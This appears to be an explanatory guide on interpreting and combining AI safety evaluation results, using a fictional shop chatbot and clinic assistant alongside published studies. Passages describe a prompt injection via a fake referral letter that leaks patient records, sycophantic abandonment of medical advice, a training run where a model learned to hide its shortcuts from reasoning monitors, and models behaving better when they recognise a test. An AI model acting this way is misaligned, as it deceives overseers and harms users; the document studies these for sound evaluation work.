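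### The parts of a relevance statement

A useful statement has six parts. The table illustrates them with the shop's test of whether its chatbot exceeds the refund limit.

| Part | What the evaluator writes | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The test, the version of the system and the scoring rule | The chatbot paid more than $100 without approval in 10 of 500 simulated arguments |
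| Property | What the score stands for | The chatbot's tendency to break a rule under pressure |
| Risk | The harm that could follow, and who would suffer it | The shop loses money to customers who threaten bad reviews |
| Differences | How the test differs from real use | Simulated customers gave up after six messages, and real ones may not |
| Uncertainty | The range of plausible values and the likely sources of error | About 1% to 4%, or wider if the violations cluster in a few scenarios |
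| Decision | The result that would change what happens next | Above 1%, the shop will block large payments in the payment tool |

ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) that evaluators publish much of the same information. It also wants them to disclose any ties to the developer and to say whether a result concerns one question from a typical user or hundreds of attempts to get a forbidden answer. It expects more detail about systems that could do more harm.

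According to ISED, almost every evaluation should come with a confidence interval. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right isn't necessarily better. If both models answered the same 100 questions, evaluators can learn more by comparing them question by question.

The date of a test also matters, because some correct answers change over time. ISED gives the example of asking who the prime minister of Canada is. The shop would have the same problem if it cut its return period from 30 days to 14 but kept scoring answers against the old policy.

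### Linking a test to a threat

Developers usually publish their safety results in a model report, or system card, when they release a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for these reports, developed with advice from 23 experts. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities that someone could misuse. Three concern threat relevance.

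To meet the first, a developer has to name the ability a benchmark measures and the threat model it informs, including the type of attacker. In the standard's sample text, the attackers are a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups, so the sample benchmark tests whether a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. The sample includes the caveat that the questions don't cover pathogens people have used as weapons.

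Under the second criterion, the developer has to say which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks the ability, and whether it chose these scores before running the test. In the sample text, a score below 60%, the level of human novices, rules out expert-level troubleshooting. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the ability, so more testing is necessary.

A low score on multiple-choice questions is stronger evidence that a model can't help with real laboratory work than a high score is that it can, because the questions are probably much easier than the work. Similarly, a learner who fails a written driving test is probably not ready to drive, but one who passes may still be unable to park. However, a low score rules out an ability only if the model wasn't refusing to answer or deliberately underperforming.

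The third criterion is a sample question and answer, with a note on whether they are typical of the test. Developers can black out the dangerous details.

A report can meet every criterion in the standard and still describe a poor test or a dangerous model. McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard to rate how much a reader can learn from a report, and they warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

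### What three developers left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers made separate assessments, and all three researchers then settled any disagreements. The companies also had a chance to object.

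Of the 23 criteria in their count, eight were each fully met by at least one report for at least one benchmark, another eight were partly met at best, and seven were not met by any report. No report contained a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without those results, a reader can't tell whether any score would have delayed the release.

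The Gemini report compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of these comparisons favours the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test. Still, the original chart showed only that Gemini had improved, not that it already performed about as well as experts.

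The o3 report shows that the format of a test can change how two models compare. OpenAI gave o3 and an earlier model, o1, virology questions with one correct choice each, and both scored 59%. On a harder version, in which a model has to identify every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The tie suggested that o3 was no better than o1 at virology troubleshooting, but the easier version may have been unable to separate them. The benchmark's makers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, so OpenAI could not have followed their advice.

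All three people who made the comparison also helped write the standard, and others might care less about some of the missing details. The reports are more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving.

### Evaluation Cards

Since then, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has introduced a public tool that collects results from many sources and points out what is missing from each. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For each result, the tool shows whether the published settings are sufficient to repeat the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score and whether the score is comparable with others.

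The tool has two views of the same data. The researcher's view shows exactly which settings are missing. The policymaker's view describes the gap in a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented," and has short notes on what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The tool doesn't give grades, because its purpose is to make omissions visible.

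At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had nothing to check it against. Scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in about half of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric.

The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for. The true figure is probably higher, because the tool had matched a detailed description to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Some of the missing information may be in papers it had not processed.

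Evaluation Cards can help an evaluator write the parts of a relevance statement that concern the test. The shop still has to write the parts about its own customers and decision.

### From a score to exposure

One fact about a deployment that changes the meaning of a score is how often users make the kind of request in question. Yu and colleagues combine the two in a formula:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of such requests in real use

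The result is the share of all requests that are of the harmful type and get an answer. Yu and colleagues illustrate the formula with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku and request shares from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The last column below shows the formula's results for their figures.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Answered, per million requests |
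|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The refusal rates differ by at most about 17 percentage points, but the exposure for sexual content is about 800 times that for self-harm.

The last two rows differ from the published table, which lists an exposure of 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content. The formula gives about 0.0015 and 0.009, respectively. Yu and colleagues probably mixed up two rows, because elsewhere in the paper the refusal rate is 84.8% for violence and 80.6% for sexual content. With those rates, the exposure would be 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content. With either set of refusal rates, sexual content has the highest exposure, whereas the published table puts violence first.

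Exposure still doesn't measure harm. An answer about sex may do no damage to the adult who asked for it, while one bad answer about self-harm could contribute to a death. An answer can also help, for example by encouraging someone to call a crisis line. The formula also assumes that a deployment's users ask for the same things as WildChat's users, and that their requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's prompts.

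Estimating harm from exposure takes more steps, each with its own uncertainty. As a rough illustration rather than a prediction, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright claims might cost a platform with 3.6 million queries a year. They assume that 1% of queries are relevant attacks, that the model fails on 0.6% of those, that 0.2% of the failures lead to a claim, and that a claim costs $31,591. This gives 0.43 claims a year and an expected annual cost of about $14,000, although in most years the platform would pay nothing. At their high-severity figure of $2.9 million per claim, the expected annual cost would be about $1.25 million.

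Total exposure also depends on how popular a model is. In Yu and colleagues' trial benchmark on adolescent mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a good answer 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health ministry could use that figure to decide which company to approach first, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two products. Yu and colleagues state that the figure is not an estimate of the probability of harm or the number of teenagers who suffer it.

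### A worked example with a clinic's assistant

Consider a fictional clinic whose assistant reads patients' messages and flags the urgent ones for a nurse. The clinic receives 20,000 messages a month, and 2% of them, or 400, are urgent. In a test with 60 urgent messages, the assistant missed three. The expected number of missed urgent messages is:

20,000 × 0.02 × 3/60 = 20 a month

This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only three misses. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1.0% to 13.9%, so the number of monthly misses could plausibly be from about 4 to 56. That range accounts only for chance variation in the 60 test cases. If 3% of messages are urgent rather than 2%, these monthly figures all rise by half.

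Overall accuracy would be a poor metric for this assistant. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of messages and miss all 400 urgent ones. The clinic also needs to know the false alarm rate. If the assistant wrongly flags 5% of the 19,600 other messages, nurses will get 980 false alarms a month along with about 380 correct alerts, and they may start to skim all of them.

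The harm from 20 missed messages depends on how soon someone reads them. If a nurse reads every message by the evening, most misses will cause a delay of a few hours. If nobody reads the unflagged messages until Monday, a patient with chest pain could die over the weekend.

Deciding before a test which result would be good enough can show that the test is too small. Suppose the clinic will rely on the assistant only if it can be confident of no more than eight misses a month, a rate of 2%. Even if the assistant had caught all 60 urgent messages, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 5%, or 20 misses a month. The clinic would need about 150 urgent messages without a miss to meet its limit.

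### Four relevance statements

The same clinic might write the statements below for four of its tests. The results are fictional. The first statement concerns a medical-knowledge benchmark:

The underlying model correctly answered 940 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams (94%, with a 95% interval of 92% to 95%). The score is a proxy for medical knowledge and helps in assessing the risk that the assistant gives wrong advice because it lacks that knowledge. Unlike the exam questions, the messages from the clinic's patients are short and incomplete and don't include a list of possible answers. The developer tested the model without the clinic's instructions, and the model may have seen some of the questions in training. The clinic decided beforehand to reject any model that scored below 80%, but it does not treat a higher score as evidence that the assistant is safe with patients.

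For a red-team result, the clinic has no monthly estimate to offer:

Four testers had ten hours each to try to make the assistant reveal another patient's records. One succeeded by hiding instructions in a fake referral letter, and the method worked in 6 of 20 repeats. This result measures the assistant's resistance to deliberate attack and helps the clinic assess the risk that a stranger obtains confidential records. The testers knew the assistant's instructions, which most outsiders do not, but a real attacker could spend more than ten hours. The method's success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%, and nobody knows how many people would try it. The clinic had decided that any repeatable disclosure would stop the release, so it will restrict the assistant to the logged-in patient's records and repeat the test.

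The third statement is for a sycophancy test:

In 200 simulated conversations, a patient insisted on a false belief, such as that one good blood-pressure reading makes it safe to stop taking tablets. The assistant abandoned its correct advice in 14 of them (7%, 95% interval 4% to 11%). This rate is evidence of a tendency to please patients at the expense of accuracy, which could lead someone to stop a necessary treatment. Every simulated patient argued, but most real patients will not, so the rate doesn't apply to all conversations. A language model played the patients and may have been more or less persuasive than a real person. The clinic had decided to send conversations about stopping a medicine to a nurse if the rate exceeded 5%, and it will now do so.

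The last statement is for the test of urgent messages:

The complete assistant missed 3 of 60 urgent messages (5%). The clinic uses this rate to estimate how well the assistant recognises urgency in a patient's own words, and so to assess the risk that a patient gets care too late. Nurses wrote the test messages, which are probably clearer than those of frightened patients. With 400 urgent messages a month, the clinic expects about 20 misses (range 4 to 56), before allowing for this difference in clarity. The clinic will not rely on the assistant until a larger test supports a limit of eight misses a month. Until then, a nurse will read every message within two hours.

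The benchmark has the most impressive score of the four, but it tells the clinic least about its own patients.

### When developers train on a metric

A relevance statement can become wrong even if the deployment stays the same. A metric is useful when it rises and falls with a property that is harder to observe. Training a model to improve the metric can break that link. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

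*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example that Google found in a small training run, which was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of a shortcut in a model's reasoning are normally a useful sign that it is taking one, but the penalty rewarded the model for leaving out those mentions, whether or not it stopped taking shortcuts.

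Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. An evaluator who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less.

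In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway.

The clinic could have a similar problem if its supplier rewarded replies that included "see a doctor today". The assistant might add the phrase to every reply, and patients would learn to ignore it.

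A relevance statement should therefore record whether anyone has trained the system on the test or something close to it. The clinic should also withhold some test cases from the supplier and track a measure that nobody uses in training, such as how many unflagged messages nurses later judge to be urgent.

### What to keep private

A complete relevance statement for a red-team result could help someone repeat the attack. The clinic's statement mentions a fake referral letter, for example, and publishing that detail before the repair would put patients' records at risk.

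ISED recommends tailoring disclosures to the audience. The clinic could tell the public that one of four testers had obtained a record and that it was repairing the fault. It could give a regulator the method in confidence, and the assistant's developer the full transcripts, which the developer needs for the repair.

ISED also advises against publishing test questions that contain dangerous knowledge. Evaluators can instead explain how they created and checked the questions, and perhaps publish harmless imitations. For other benchmarks, the main concern is contamination. Developers can use published questions to generate similar training material, so, according to ISED, evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce the risk substantially. Evaluators still disagree about how many to withhold.

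Under STREAM, a developer can leave out a hazardous detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent body and that body vouches for it in the report. This is a reasonable compromise, but readers have to trust that the body is competent and free to criticise the developer. McCaslin and colleagues point to Merck, which for five years obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx, as a warning of what can happen when a company controls the evidence about its own product.

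Security is rarely a good reason to omit the rest of a relevance statement, because an attacker gains little from knowing how many cases a test had, how wide the margin of error was or when the developer chose its threshold. Developers can even publish sample questions with the sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI did with one in 2024, but none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined a year later contained any.

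## Combining the results of different tests

The clinic's four relevance statements explain its test results one at a time, but its managers have to make a single decision about the assistant. They can't average a 94% exam score with a 7% sycophancy rate, because the two numbers measure different things. Assessors can instead convert results to a common scale, use them to estimate the probability of each step towards a harm, or present them as evidence in an argument that the system is safe.

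### NIST's ARIA pilot

The meal-planner and television scores in the first section came from a pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST programme that puts different kinds of evidence on a common scale. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, which used preset prompts, red-teaming and field tests (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

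*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) uses three harmless scenarios to represent more serious risks. TV Spoilers represents the risk of revealing dangerous information. Meal Planner represents the risk that a system works less well for some groups of people. Pathfinder, which gives travel advice, represents the risk of confidently stated falsehoods. Members of the public can safely take part in these scenarios, but an application that keeps the ending of a television series secret might still give away instructions for a weapon.

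Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. They looked for guardrail violations, in which an application either released forbidden content or withheld permitted content, so an application couldn't do well by refusing everything. The programme didn't tell annotators which kind of test a dialogue came from, although Schwartz and colleagues expected some red-team attacks to be easy to recognise. Red-teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires, for example about how many attacks had worked or how helpful the answers were.

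Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, call the scoring method a measurement tree. It converts every label and questionnaire answer to a number from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk, and then combines the numbers in stages. For Meal Planner, the calculation includes these steps:

1. In red-teaming, the annotators' labels give scores for eight items, from 3.05 for answers that didn't reflect the question to 4.88 for unnatural dialogue. The mean is 3.74.
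2. The red-teamers' questionnaires give 1.89 for successful attacks and 4.20 for irrelevant information, with a mean of 3.05.
3. The mean of the annotators' score and the red-teamers' score is the red-teaming score, 3.39.
4. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores, which is 6.30 from the preset prompts.

The last two columns below compare this maximum with the mean of the three tests, which is not part of the published results.

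| Application | Preset prompts | Red-teaming | Field test | Overall score (maximum) | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

Each application did worst in a different kind of test. A mean would give Meal Planner the same score as an application that got 4.16 in all three tests, and would hide how badly Meal Planner did on the preset prompts. Schwartz and colleagues designed the index to stop strengths in one area from obscuring weaknesses in another. A developer can follow the tree down to find the cause of a high score. For example, Meal Planner's worst item on the preset prompts was failing to work as claimed, which scored 9.00.

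Taking the maximum has drawbacks too. If Meal Planner's red-teaming score rose from 3.39 to 6.00, its overall score would stay at 6.30. Each additional test also adds another chance of an unusually bad score, so the maximum tends to rise with the number of tests. The smallest tests have the most erratic scores, so they can easily determine the overall result.

### What the pilot's scores can support

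The preset tests were very small, with three prompts for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner. The three published trees covered 19 field testers, 51 red-teamers and 196 sessions in total.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for Meal Planner's conflicting results. Users may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, the application may handle single scripted questions badly, or the preset prompts may not resemble real meal planning. Scores from the lower levels of the tree count against the first explanation. Annotators rated both the preset and the field-test dialogues on five shared items, and their average was 6.30 for the preset dialogues and 2.84 for the field test. Users' inattention can't explain that gap, because annotators gave both sets of ratings.

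The annotators' labels were uncertain. Before calibration, in which annotators discuss difficult cases, they marked 185 guardrail violations and 445 non-violations, and could not decide 111 times. The calibrated results contain 49 violations and 218 non-violations. The share of violations among the yes-or-no labels fell from 29% to 18%, although the two sets differ in size and may not cover the same dialogues. Under the design, annotators try to reach a consensus, and NIST records any remaining disagreement instead of settling it by majority vote.

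Some items may not distinguish between applications. In red-teaming, all three applications scored 4.69 for low-value information, and in the field test they scored 7.41 or 7.42. Only two annotators worked on the category that includes this item, and they made 65 annotations.

The items also had equal weight in the pilot, so a guardrail violation, such as a recipe with nuts for someone allergic to them, counted no more than out-of-date information. The score therefore cannot replace an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is. NIST plans to explore different weights. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that later versions will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to their own tolerance for risk, and that ARIA is not a certification programme.

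NIST warns against comparing the three applications' scores. Each application did a different task, and the pilot didn't account for measurement uncertainty. Meal Planner's score of 6.30 is a reason to investigate its answers, but it isn't evidence that Meal Planner is more dangerous than Pathfinder.

### Quantitative risk models

A quantitative risk model covers a harm from its start to its consequences. For misuse, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of people who attempt the harm, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

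Suppose 50 dishonest customers a year each try four times to get a refund they aren't owed, and each success costs the shop $140. The shop has tested each step a fraud requires.

| Step | Source of the estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot believes a false promise of a refund | Red-teaming | 20% |
| Having believed it, the chatbot pays without approval | Alignment evaluation | 30% |
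| Employees don't stop the payment in time | Observation at work | 50% |

The chance that an attempt succeeds is:

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.03

With 200 attempts a year, the shop should expect six fraudulent refunds and a loss of $840. If the probability in the second row could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the expected loss ranges from $280 to $1,680. The shop can use ranges like this to decide which step to test further.

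A harm can also happen by more than one route. If a fraudster tries two independent routes with success probabilities P₁ and P₂, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)

For example, a fraudster might have a 3% chance of persuading the chatbot and a 2% chance of tricking it with instructions hidden in an email. The formula gives 4.9%. But if the same employees check both payments, the routes aren't independent, so Murray and colleagues calculate the shared step once instead of combining the totals for the two routes.

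The shop measured its probabilities directly, but nobody can do this for a serious cyberattack. Murray and colleagues instead ask experts to estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a step if the hardest task its AI model could do were a particular benchmark task. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and revise them. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the total risk each time, which produces a range of results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks and estimates how much each factor contributes to the extra harm from AI.

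To test whether experts would accept whatever figures they were shown, the researchers falsified three of 12 probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one expert.

Experts can spend up to a month working part-time on a single model, and the models can still miss important risks. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues assume that a harm can't happen by a route outside the model, so the estimate will be too low if attackers find one. They also expect to underestimate the total risk where extreme losses are possible, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss.

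### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the reasons for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence behind each reason. It starts with a conclusion and breaks it down into claims that would justify it, whereas a risk model follows events in the order they would happen. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites work on safety cases in industry and healthcare. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

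The shop might argue that it can release its chatbot with a payment tool, based on these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop knows the main ways the chatbot could cause harm | Interviews with customers and employees, and old complaints | A serious complaint of a new kind |
| The chatbot can't pay more than $100 without approval | The payment tool's code, and red-teamers' failed attempts to split a refund | Another way to issue a refund |
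| Employees will notice most false refund rules | Observation during busy periods | Employees who check more carefully while someone is watching |

In a safety case, interviews and observation can support a claim without being turned into a score. It is therefore the most natural place for evidence that is hard to count, such as a nurse's explanation of why colleagues ignore certain warnings. The shop also has to explain why each piece of evidence supports a claim.

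Doubts accumulate in a long argument. Suppose five claims must all be true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Without assuming independence, the assessor can only conclude that the probability is between 75% and 95%. Ensuring that it is at least 95% without that assumption would require 99% confidence in every claim. Murray and colleagues point out this problem in attempts to quantify safety cases, and acknowledge that their own method partly shares it.

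### When results conflict

An assessor can resolve some conflicts between test results by checking what each test measured. In the Penda trial, for example, experts approved of most of the assistant's advice that came with red warnings, but clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of it. Both results can be right, because the quality of advice and the chance that someone follows it are separate steps in a risk model.

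Two tests can also give different results for the same step. Red-teamers might find that the shop's chatbot accepts 20% of false promises, while a test with simulated customers gives 2%. The experts would have to judge which group is more like real fraudsters, or use a range that includes both figures.

A measurement tree shows the conflicting scores at its lower levels, but a fixed rule determines the overall score. If that rule is to take the maximum, the worst result becomes the overall score, even when it comes from the least reliable test. This may have happened with Meal Planner, whose overall score came from eight prompts.

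In a safety case, the shop would have to answer the unfavourable result or weaken its claim. This allows judgements that a formula can't make, such as dismissing a result because the testers used an old version of the chatbot. But the people who write a safety case often want the release to go ahead and may be too quick to dismiss unfavourable results. As with its pass levels, the shop should decide in advance which results would defeat each claim.

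### Evidence counted twice

Greenberg and colleagues included each item only once in each branch of the tree. This prevents exact duplicates, but different items can still measure much the same thing. In the field test, each application received the same score for "unhelpful" as for "dissatisfying".

This overlap affected TV Spoilers. Its questionnaire scores were 5.00 for "unhelpful", "dissatisfying" and "incomplete", 1.67 for "inaccurate" and 0 for "unsafe". NIST took the median, 5.00. If NIST had merged the "unhelpful" and "dissatisfying" items, the median would have been about 3.3 and the field-test score would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.46. The application's worst result would then have been its red-teaming score of 3.55. Taking the mean of the original five items would have had almost the same effect.

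Double counting in a risk model can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the shop's testers had measured how often the chatbot overpays in all fraudulent conversations, including those in which it never believed the customer. They would have found 6%, which is 20% of 30%. If they then multiplied this figure by the 20% from the first step, they would count that step twice and underestimate the risk by a factor of five. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded, and leave out steps that could fail only for a reason an earlier step already covers.

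A safety case can have the same problem if its writers cite one red-teaming exercise to support several claims. The case then appears to have more evidence than it does, and a flaw in that exercise would weaken all the claims. Listing each source once, with every claim that depends on it, would make the reuse easier to see.

### Faults that several tests share

Different tests can all be wrong for the same reason. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, it may pass an alignment evaluation, a red-teaming exercise and a simulation of its intended use. Passing all three may then provide little more evidence of safety than passing one.

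*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models this problem for reviewers of AI systems, using a method that engineers apply to machines with backup parts. Let c be the probability that a shared cause makes every test miss a fault, and r the probability that each test misses it for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. The probability that all k tests miss the fault is:

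c + (1 − c)rᵏ

Adding tests reduces only the second term. The table below applies the formula to tests that each have a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. In the right-hand column, half of that chance comes from a shared cause, so c is 10% and r is about 11%.

| Number of tests | All miss the fault, no shared cause | All miss the fault, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
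| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to be acceptable or to have the fault, and an acceptable model always passes. If the tests shared no cause of error, five passes would reduce the probability of a fault from 50% to 0.03% under the likelihood-ratio method that Kaur uses. With the shared cause, five passes would reduce it to about 9%.

This calculation assumes that the shared cause always misleads every test, but a model might recognise four tests and not the fifth. The figures that assume no shared cause are optimistic, because tests with nothing obvious in common can still miss the same difficult cases.

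*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how strongly failures can be linked. In 6,000 trials, two AI agents based on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. The link was weaker, but still present, between agents based on models from different companies. The trials measured task failures, and grading mistakes may be less closely linked. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a second AI judge based on the same model is independent of the first.

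A risk model can represent a shared cause explicitly. For example, if an attacker's skill affects several steps, Murray and colleagues can connect those steps to a single estimate of skill. They simplify other links, such as the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack that usually works. ARIA's trees don't represent shared causes, although the same small group of annotators labelled dialogues from all three kinds of test. If those annotators were too lenient about guardrail violations, all three scores would be too low.

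In a safety case, a shared cause is easy to overlook because each claim can look well supported. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that an overall safety assessment can be wrong even when every study in it is correct, if the assessors misjudge how the studies' uncertainties are related. It mentions Bayesian networks as a way to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Assessors could instead use only a few key studies, but the result would then depend on which studies they judge most important.

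Evidence with a different weakness can be more valuable than another good test of the same kind. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly recommends that researchers often favour safety techniques that fail for different reasons, even if they fail more frequently. In the example above, a sixth test that shared the other tests' cause of failure would leave the chance of missing the fault at about 10%. The shop could instead review payment records during a small release. Even if this caught only half of faulty chatbots, it would cut that chance to about 5%, provided that whatever misled the tests didn't affect the chatbot's behaviour with real customers.

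## Choosing the tests and deciding who runs them

Few assessors have the resources to run five or six different tests on one system. Suppose the shop has 80 hours of employees' time for testing before its chatbot's planned release. It has to decide which tests to run, how thorough to make each one, and whether to bring in an outside tester.

### Starting from the decision

INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, recommends that evaluators with limited resources first establish what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. The recommendation comes from its 2026 post *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?*, as summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

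A test that can't change the decision isn't worth running, however accurate it is. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 20% chance that its chatbot has a fault that would cost $10,000 before anyone noticed. If there were a fault, a test would catch it 80% of the time. If there were no fault, the test would raise a false alarm 10% of the time. When the test finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls to about 5%, which leaves an expected loss of $526. A block on large payments would cost $500 and prevent the loss. Since that is less than the expected loss, the shop should install the block even after a clean result, so it can skip the test.

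Now suppose the only remedy is to have an employee approve every refund, at a cost of $3,000. Without a test, the shop would accept the expected loss of $2,000. After an alarm, the probability of a fault would be 67% and the expected loss about $6,700, so the shop would pay for the approvals. After a clean result, the expected loss would be $526, so it would not. With a 24% chance of an alarm and a 76% chance of a clean result, the shop's average cost would be $1,120 before paying for the test. The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than $880.

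The shop would have to guess most of these inputs, so the $880 is only a rough guide. The calculation is more useful for showing whether any plausible result would change the shop's choice.

### Cheap tests first

INESIA also recommends starting with light tests to find out quickly whether there is a reason to look deeper. For the shop, which has now installed the block, the first 40 hours might look like this:

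| Work | Hours | Result that would lead to more testing |
|---|---|---|
| Read 50 old conversations about refunds | 5 | Customers use a trick the shop hadn't considered |
| Send 30 difficult messages to a copy of the chatbot | 5 | One invented refund rule |
| Red-team the payment tool | 30 | One unauthorised refund of more than $100 |

The other 40 hours are for following up whatever these tests find.

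The red-teaming goes ahead even if the two cheaper tests find nothing, because the possible loss is large. Thirty messages without a failure give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate. That bound may be low enough for clumsy wording, but it is far too high for a fault that could empty an account.

It helps if a quick first test errs towards false alarms, because a deeper test can correct them, whereas nobody follows up a fault that the first test missed.

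In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a best-practice document that applies the same approach within a single test. Evaluators begin with a small run to check that the software works, and start the full run only when they are confident in the set-up.

The document also gives advice on elicitation, which means drawing an ability out of a model by adjusting prompts and settings. Evaluators who make these adjustments using the final test questions will get a score that is too high. The network therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate sets, with two to five for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. With 200 questions, that could mean 5, 145 and 50. But even if the model passes all 50 final questions, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 6%, so an assessor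 who mainly needs a precise failure rate should reserve more questions for the final test.

This guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and leaves out red-teaming, propensity evaluations, uplift trials and the interpretation of results. The network also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score. The guidance gives assessors little help in deciding when to move on to a more expensive kind of test.

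### NIST's draft framework

NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft covers a wider range of tests. NIST describes it as a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the stages, which the shop could follow like this:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The shop states what it needs to know, such as whether the chatbot can safely handle refunds.
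2. **Define and construct.** It chooses what to measure and builds the tests.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs them.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out what the results mean for the release.

The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, approves of this but expects growing pressure to standardise the process, because auditors want evidence and executives want results they can understand. He considers these wishes reasonable, but warns that completing the process could come to matter more than understanding the results. Before relying on any result, he would ask what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose those measurements, which assumptions affected the results, and what it didn't test. The last question is especially useful to a buyer whose only evidence is a supplier's report.

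### Questions without an agreed answer

The network has published a list of points on which its members agree and questions that remain open, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The open questions are:

- whether evaluations should use risk models, meaning accounts of how the measured property could lead to real harm
- what evaluators should prioritise
- what information they should share
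- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole systems as well as models

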